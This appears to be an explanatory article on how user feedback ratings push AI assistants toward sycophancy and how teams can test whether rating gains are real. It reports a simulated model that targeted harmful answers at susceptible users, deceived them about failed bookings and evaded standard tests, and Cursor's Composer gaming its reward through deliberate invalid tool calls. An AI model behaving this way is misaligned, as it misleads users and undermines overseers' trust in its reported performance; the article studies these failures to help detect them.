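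People don't always prefer the more agreeable answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in three public collections of human comparisons. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

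Chatbot Arena's votes come from members of the public judging answers to their own prompts, so it is the closest of the three to thumbs ratings. Community Alignment used annotators from five countries. The difference could reflect what people want for themselves, or who chooses to vote. Either way, a team can't assume its own users reward flattery as much as Cheng's participants did, or as little as Community Alignment's annotators did.

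### Sycophancy since 2025

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists lower sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5, released in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI figures in which the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5. In early live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users.

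Some users disliked the new model and found it colder, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They also report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI soon let customers choose a friendlier personality. A year later, the company was still working to make ChatGPT disagree when it should, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from PCW Plus.

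Sycophancy can also arise without thumbs ratings. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models at successive stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. Those models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, but every later version gave way more often, including versions only fine-tuned on example answers. Sycophancy in a model trained on user ratings therefore doesn't show that the ratings caused it. Testing that would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

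### A simulation with a few susceptible users

Average results can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small chat models with KTO on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. The trained model gave such answers to those users, whom it could recognise from clues in the conversation, and behaved normally with the rest. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

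Using another model to filter harmful examples out of the training data helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, and training then favoured subtle attempts to talk users out of booking.

Even if users had rated every response, both problems would have occurred, because the susceptible users approved of harmful answers and users in the booking task couldn't see that a booking had failed. Letting users choose what to rate could still make things worse. If the susceptible 2% rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 17% of the ratings.

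Williams and colleagues used simulated feedback instead of real users, and they acknowledge that it isn't representative in every setting. Their results therefore show what this kind of training can do, but not how often these effects occur in products. Later evidence confirms that newer models respond differently depending on the information they are given about a user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They didn't train the models on user ratings, so this shows only that a profile can affect the answer.

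### Coding tools that record every response

Code-completion tools come close to getting a rating for every answer. They suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion, usually with the Tab key, or keeps typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that records an acceptance if the user presses Tab and a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system labels every suggestion shown, so it doesn't have to account for users who give no rating.

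The labels can still misrepresent quality, since a programmer may accept code with a hidden bug or reject good code because it arrived too late. The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the tool shows. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites a filter from GitHub researchers that hid 25% of generated suggestions; users would have rejected 95% of those hidden. If users would have accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions without such a filter, they would see 750 with it and accept about 288. The acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 38%, even though users would accept slightly fewer suggestions and the underlying model would be the same.

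A second measure can expose this. *Mellum* (2025) reports that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tracks both the acceptance rate and the share of all code written with completion. In the example, that share would fall slightly if the accepted suggestions stayed the same length.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for training Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

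Training also taught Composer to avoid being scored. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.4, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

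Discarding examples can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose Composer attempts 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. It completes 66 tasks. If it instead abandons every hard task and those examples are discarded, it completes only 54, but its measured success rate rises from 66% to 90%.

A second problem was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor's monitoring showed that the editing rate was falling, and Cursor changed the reward. Asking more questions could also have raised the share of edits that survived, because only safer edits would remain, so that share is best read alongside the editing rate.

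If Cursor had collected a rating for every attempt, including abandoned ones, neither tactic would have worked so easily. Here the ratings were missing because of Cursor's own rules for collecting data, so the company could correct the problem without knowing anything about users' reporting habits.

### How retraining changes the next set of ratings

Each release changes the training data for the next one. The new model gives different answers, which can change how often users react, and users who dislike the new style may leave.

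When users leave, ratings can become biased even if everyone who stays rates every answer. Suppose an assistant has 500 users who prefer warm answers and 500 who prefer plain ones. The first group approves of 80% of warm answers and 50% of plain ones, and the second approves of 40% of warm answers and 70% of plain ones, so each style has 60% approval overall. If the company releases a warm version and some of the users who prefer plain answers leave, the remaining users' ratings will favor warm answers.

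| Users who prefer plain answers | Approval of warm answers | Approval of plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 60% |
| 350 | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| 175 | 69.6% | 55.2% |

Approval of warm answers rises by almost 10 points even though nobody has changed their mind. Retraining on these ratings would make the assistant even warmer and could drive away more people. To avoid this error, the company would have to count everyone who had the assistant at the start, including those who left.

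Retraining on new user reactions can correct some mistakes. If the extra farewells in Meta's aggressive version received no hearts, messages containing "bye" would go from receiving hearts at twice the average rate to about half the average rate. A reward model trained on the new data would learn to score them lower. Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument for Cursor, where an attempt to game the reward works like a bug report because real users notice when the work doesn't get done.

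That argument depends on users noticing the problem while their reactions can still affect training. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone found a bug a month later, Cursor could have released more than 140 new versions by then. Users may never complain about flattery, since the people in Cheng's experiments liked it and thought it was objective. Each new round of ratings would then reward it again.

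## Checking whether selective reporting could explain an improvement

After retraining an assistant, a team usually compares the new model's ratings with the old model's. Suppose thumbs-up make up 40% of the old model's ratings and 50% of the new one's. Users may like the new model better, or they may only have changed which answers they rate. The team can't tell which from the two percentages alone, but it can calculate how large a change in rating habits would produce the whole gain, then look for evidence of a change that size.

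### The change in reporting that would erase the gain

The odds of a thumbs-up among rated answers rise from 2 to 3 to even, a factor of 1.5. Those odds equal the true odds of approval divided by the reporting ratio κ, so

true odds ratio = observed odds ratio × (κ_new / κ_old)

If κ stays at 2.5, approval rises from 62.5% to 71.4%. If κ falls to 1.67, the true odds ratio is 1.5 × 0.667 = 1, so approval hasn't changed. If κ falls below 1.67, users like the new model less than the old one.

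Medical statisticians call the value at which a conclusion changes the tipping point. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports that analysts of the evoke and evoke+ trials of an Alzheimer's treatment planned to add penalties to the values they had filled in for missing patients until the main result changed. For the thumbs ratings, the tipping point is a one-third fall in κ.

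The full sensitivity curve plots the change in approval against κ_new/κ_old. Its height depends on the old model's κ, so it helps to draw one curve for each plausible value. The table gives points on three such curves, in percentage points of approval.

| κ_new / κ_old | κ_old = 1 | κ_old = 2.5 | κ_old = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.7 | −6.9 | −5.0 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +4.4 | +4.2 | +2.8 |
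| 1 | +10.0 | +8.9 | +5.7 |
| 1.25 | +15.6 | +13.3 | +8.2 |

All the curves cross zero at the same point, so a team can calculate this tipping point without knowing κ. The curves also show that the real gain may be larger than it looks if displeased users have become relatively more likely to rate.

Not knowing κ matters little here if κ is the same for both models. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, found the same pattern in a smoking cessation trial with 24% of outcomes missing. The odds ratio for smoking ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 when they made the same assumption about missing people in both groups, but from 0.40 to 1.05 when the assumptions differed, and that wider range includes 1, which means no benefit.

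Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 100,000 answers per model, and 2,300 thumbs-up and 2,300 thumbs-down ratings for the new one, the 95% interval for the observed odds ratio runs from 1.38 to 1.63. A 28% fall in κ would then be enough to make the data consistent with no gain. With 1,000 answers per model, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.4, which includes 1, so there are too few ratings to establish a gain. Both intervals would be wider if a few users supplied many of the ratings.

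More data narrows these intervals but does not move the tipping point. Rosenbaum (2012), in *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, makes this point about medical records, where a large study analysed naively can be more vulnerable to a small hidden bias than a small study, because its margin of error is narrower.

Worst-case ranges are again too wide to help, since the change in approval could be anywhere from −95 to +96 points. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) suggests working backwards from such ranges to a tipping point when nobody can specify the missing-data assumptions in advance.

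### Is a fall of one third plausible?

Even a fall of one third requires only a few people to change their behaviour. Among 1,000 answers, ten more thumbs-up from the 625 satisfied users would be enough, as would ten fewer thumbs-down from the 375 dissatisfied ones.

Rosenbaum's measure of hidden bias, Γ, gives a rough sense of scale. It is the factor by which two people who look alike in the records might differ in their odds of receiving a treatment. According to *Design sensitivity in observational studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004), it would take a Γ of 6 to explain away one study's link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, but only 1.3 to explain away another's link between coffee and heart attacks. The thumbs comparison has a Γ of 1.5, which is much closer to the coffee study's value. This means that if approval hasn't changed, the odds that a rating came from the new model are 1.5 times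 as high for a thumbs-up as for a thumbs-down.

It can help to think about a specific unrecorded trait, such as a taste for praise. Under a formula for matched pairs in Rosenbaum's 2012 paper, a trait that doubles both the odds of treatment and the odds of the outcome gives a Γ of 1.25. A Γ of 1.5 requires a trait that multiplies both by about 2.6. For ratings, the odds of having the trait would have to be about 2.6 times as high among the new model's raters as among the old model's, and the trait would also have to multiply the odds of approval by about 2.6.

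Morandi and Viswanathan argue that κ describes how people use the buttons, so an estimate should carry over from one model to the next as long as the interface stays the same. If so, κ couldn't fall and the whole gain would be real. But their own prior for κ easily covers both 2.5 and 1.67. If two models' values were unrelated draws from that prior, κ would fall by a third or more about 32% of the time. If κ typically changed by about 20% between releases, a fall that large would happen about 2% of the time. Their argument therefore depends on how much κ drifts, which a team can learn only by measuring κ at several releases.

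There is no general cut-off for a safe tipping point. In *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, Eriksson (2026) proposes labels such as "stable" and "sensitive" for patient questionnaires, but recommends adapting them to the smallest difference that patients would notice. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends first comparing the people who dropped out with those who stayed. Tipping-point analysis is simple, but less familiar than you might expect. Eriksson found it in none of 61 registry studies that discussed missing data.

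### A worse model with better ratings

κ can fall even if no user changes any habit. Take the earlier example of a correct but unwelcome answer, with 70% approval and a κ of 8, and a flattering one, with 60% approval and a κ of 0.6. Suppose an assistant gives only these two kinds of answer, and the new model flatters more often.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 29% | 49% |
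| True approval | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Thumbs-up per 100,000 answers | 1,367 | 1,827 |
| Thumbs-down per 100,000 answers | 2,052 | 1,812 |
| Thumbs-up among ratings | 40% | 50% |
| Overall κ | 3.06 | 1.85 |

Ratings improve by ten points while approval falls by two. The buttons and the reporting rates for each kind of answer are unchanged, so overall κ falls by 40% only because the mix of answers has changed. This kind of failure is the most worrying because training on ratings is likely to produce it.

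### Six checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The first three checks need only a full log, while the others need new data. Choosing the outcomes and thresholds before seeing any results prevents a team from stopping at the first check that gives the result it wants. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, summarises trial guidance that likewise requires researchers to plan their sensitivity analyses in advance and to make sure each one addresses the same quantity as the main analysis.

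| Check | What a failure looks like | Does it catch reporting that depends on the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total rating rate | A jump or drop too large for a change in approval to explain | Only if the total changes a lot |
| 2. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down shares separately | Thumbs-up don't rise, or thumbs-down don't fall | Often misses it |
| 3. Results within topic and user group | The gain disappears within groups, or comes from a few users | Only if it follows the groups |
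| 4. Randomly requested ratings | Approval rises much less than a constant κ implies | Yes, if the effect on overall approval is large enough |
| 5. Answers that are right but unwelcome | The new model gives them less often | Yes, for the cases in the test |
| 6. Outcomes other than ratings | They stay flat or get worse | Yes, if flattery doesn't improve them too |

**Rating rates.** The counts below, per 1,000 answers, all give the new model 50% thumbs-up.

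| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Approval rises to 71.4%, same habits | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Same approval, fewer complaints | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Same approval, more praise | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If reporting rates stay constant, a rise in approval must raise the thumbs-up share and lower the thumbs-down share. The last two rows do not fit this pattern, so reporting rates must have changed, although approval could have changed too. The flattering model does fit it, since its thumbs-up share rises and its thumbs-down share falls, and its total rating rate moves only from 3.4% to 3.6%.

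Assigning users to the two models at random makes the groups comparable, but the people who rate may still differ between the groups. *E-TRIALS* (2025), which describes experiments on an online tutoring system, explains that dropping people from a randomised experiment causes bias if the treatment can affect who gets dropped. Looking only at rated answers creates this problem because it drops users who don't rate, and the model can affect who rates. The team should therefore divide the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by the number of all answers shown, and define user groups by their behaviour before the experiment, such as how often they had rated in the previous month.

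In the earlier log of writing and coding answers, 62% of the ratings for writing were thumbs-up, compared with 25% for code. If writing's share of the ratings rose from 42% to 69%, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise from 40% to 50% even if the rate for each topic stayed the same. Comparing the models within each topic would reveal this. The comparison should also group examples by difficulty and length, since Frauen and colleagues warn that a ranking of models can be wrong if people tend not to rate hard or long examples.

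Morandi and Viswanathan also suggest splitting the topics more finely to see whether the estimate changes. If it does, reporting differed within the broader topics. But the estimate may be wrong even if it stays the same, as in the earlier example where displeased users rated more often in both topics.

About 430 completed ratings per model from random requests give an 80% chance of detecting the 8.9-point gain that a constant κ implies, if everyone replies or the team follows up those who don't. The team can also use these ratings to estimate κ for each model and mark it on the sensitivity curve. For the flattering model, a constant κ would imply a gain of about eight points, although the true change is a two-point fall. A sample this size would probably be too small to establish the fall, but it would make an eight-point gain look unlikely.

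**Right but unwelcome answers.** The team writes prompts for which the best answer will disappoint the user. A prompt might contain a false belief, ask for praise of a weak business plan or request something the assistant should refuse. Experts judge whether the answers are correct, without seeing the ratings or knowing which model wrote them. In the flattering example, the share of correct answers falls from 71% to 51%. A test with 100 prompts would usually detect a drop of this size. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after tests that didn't include this check.

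A model that is really better should usually improve several outcomes at once. In an idealised calculation by Rosenbaum, measuring three related outcomes instead of one raised the hidden bias needed to explain away an effect from Γ = 2.82 to Γ = 3.48. The benefit depends on the outcomes having different weaknesses. Passing software tests and completing a booking are good choices for an assistant, because flattering the user doesn't help with either. Return visits are a weaker choice, because flattery may also bring users back.

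### Why held-out ratings prove little

Developers normally test a reward model on ratings they kept out of its training data. This can reveal overfitting, but the held-out ratings come from the same people who chose to rate, so they contain the same bias.

Suppose the assistant gives the correct answer and the flattering answer equally often. One reward model has learned the true approval rate for each answer, and another has learned the share of each answer's ratings that are thumbs-up. Each model predicts a thumbs-up if its estimate is above 50%.

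| Reward model | Score for correct answer | Score for flattering answer | Accuracy on held-out ratings | Accuracy on all users' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned true approval | 70% | 60% | 51% | 65% |
| Learned rated shares | 23% | 71% | 74% | 45% |

The held-out test clearly favours the model that puts the two answers in the wrong order. Testing on later ratings or different users wouldn't help if the reporting habits were the same.

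A poor fit is more informative. Morandi and Viswanathan ran a leave-one-out test on simulated data, predicting each topic's counts from those of the other topics. The test firmly rejected the model that assumed the same reporting rates in every topic, but it barely separated their best model from a much less accurate one. They recommend using such tests only as diagnostics, and judging a correction method on simulated data where the true approval rate is known. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, however.

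### Train, look for faults or collect more data

In a hypothetical test, the team randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and shows 100,000 answers from each. The old model gets 2,000 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down, and the new one gets 2,300 of each. The team wants to know whether the new model is better and whether to use its ratings in the next round of training.

Nothing in the log looks alarming. The total rating rate fell from 5% to 4.6%, thumbs-up ratings rose, thumbs-down ratings fell, and the gain appears within every large topic and user group. If we stopped checking here, we would be assuming that κ fell by less than a third.

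The team then collects 450 requested ratings for each model. Users approve of 281 of the old model's answers (62.4%) and 288 of the new one's (64%). The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to +7.9, so the new model may be slightly better, slightly worse or the same. The estimated κ falls from 2.5 to 1.8, and the interval for κ_new/κ_old runs from 0.54 to 0.95. Reporting has almost certainly changed, and this change probably explains most of the apparent improvement.

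On 200 prompts where the correct answer is unwelcome, the old model gives that answer 142 times and the new one 118 times, a fall of 12 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points. The share of coding answers that pass automatic tests hasn't changed. These results suggest that the new model more often gives the answers users want to hear, and that this raises its ratings.

The team has three options, and each rests on different assumptions.

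| Choice | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Train on the ratings | For answers to the same prompt, κ varies less than the true odds of approval do. Users also approve of what the assistant ought to do. |
| Use the ratings only to find faults | Most thumbs-down reflect a real complaint, and a reviewer can tell whether the complaint is justified. |
| Collect more data first | Enough people reply to requests, their replies are honest, and reporting habits last long enough for the results to be useful. |

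Training is the wrong choice here because class weights could correct for an overall κ of 1.8, but not for a difference in κ between flattering and blunt answers. The unwelcome-answer test also suggests that users' approval is itself sometimes a poor guide.

Reviewers can safely start looking for faults at once, because this doesn't require representative ratings. If they read 200 randomly chosen thumbs-down answers, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a given fault that causes 1.5% or more of the complaints. They can't use this sample to estimate how common a fault is among all answers. They should also read some thumbs-up and some unrated answers, since users rarely complain about mistakes that flatter them.

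More data could make training reasonable, but the team would need to use requested ratings to estimate κ separately for flattering and blunt answers. With 400 replies per style, the margin of error for the ratio of the two κ values would be a factor of about 1.33 in either direction. With 1,600, it would be about 1.15. In the earlier example, the correct answer's odds of approval were 1.56 times the flattering answer's, so either sample would usually be enough to detect a difference in κ large enough to reverse the order of the two answers. If the true odds differed by a factor of only 1.1, neither sample would be large enough, and the team would do better to have experts choose between the answers.
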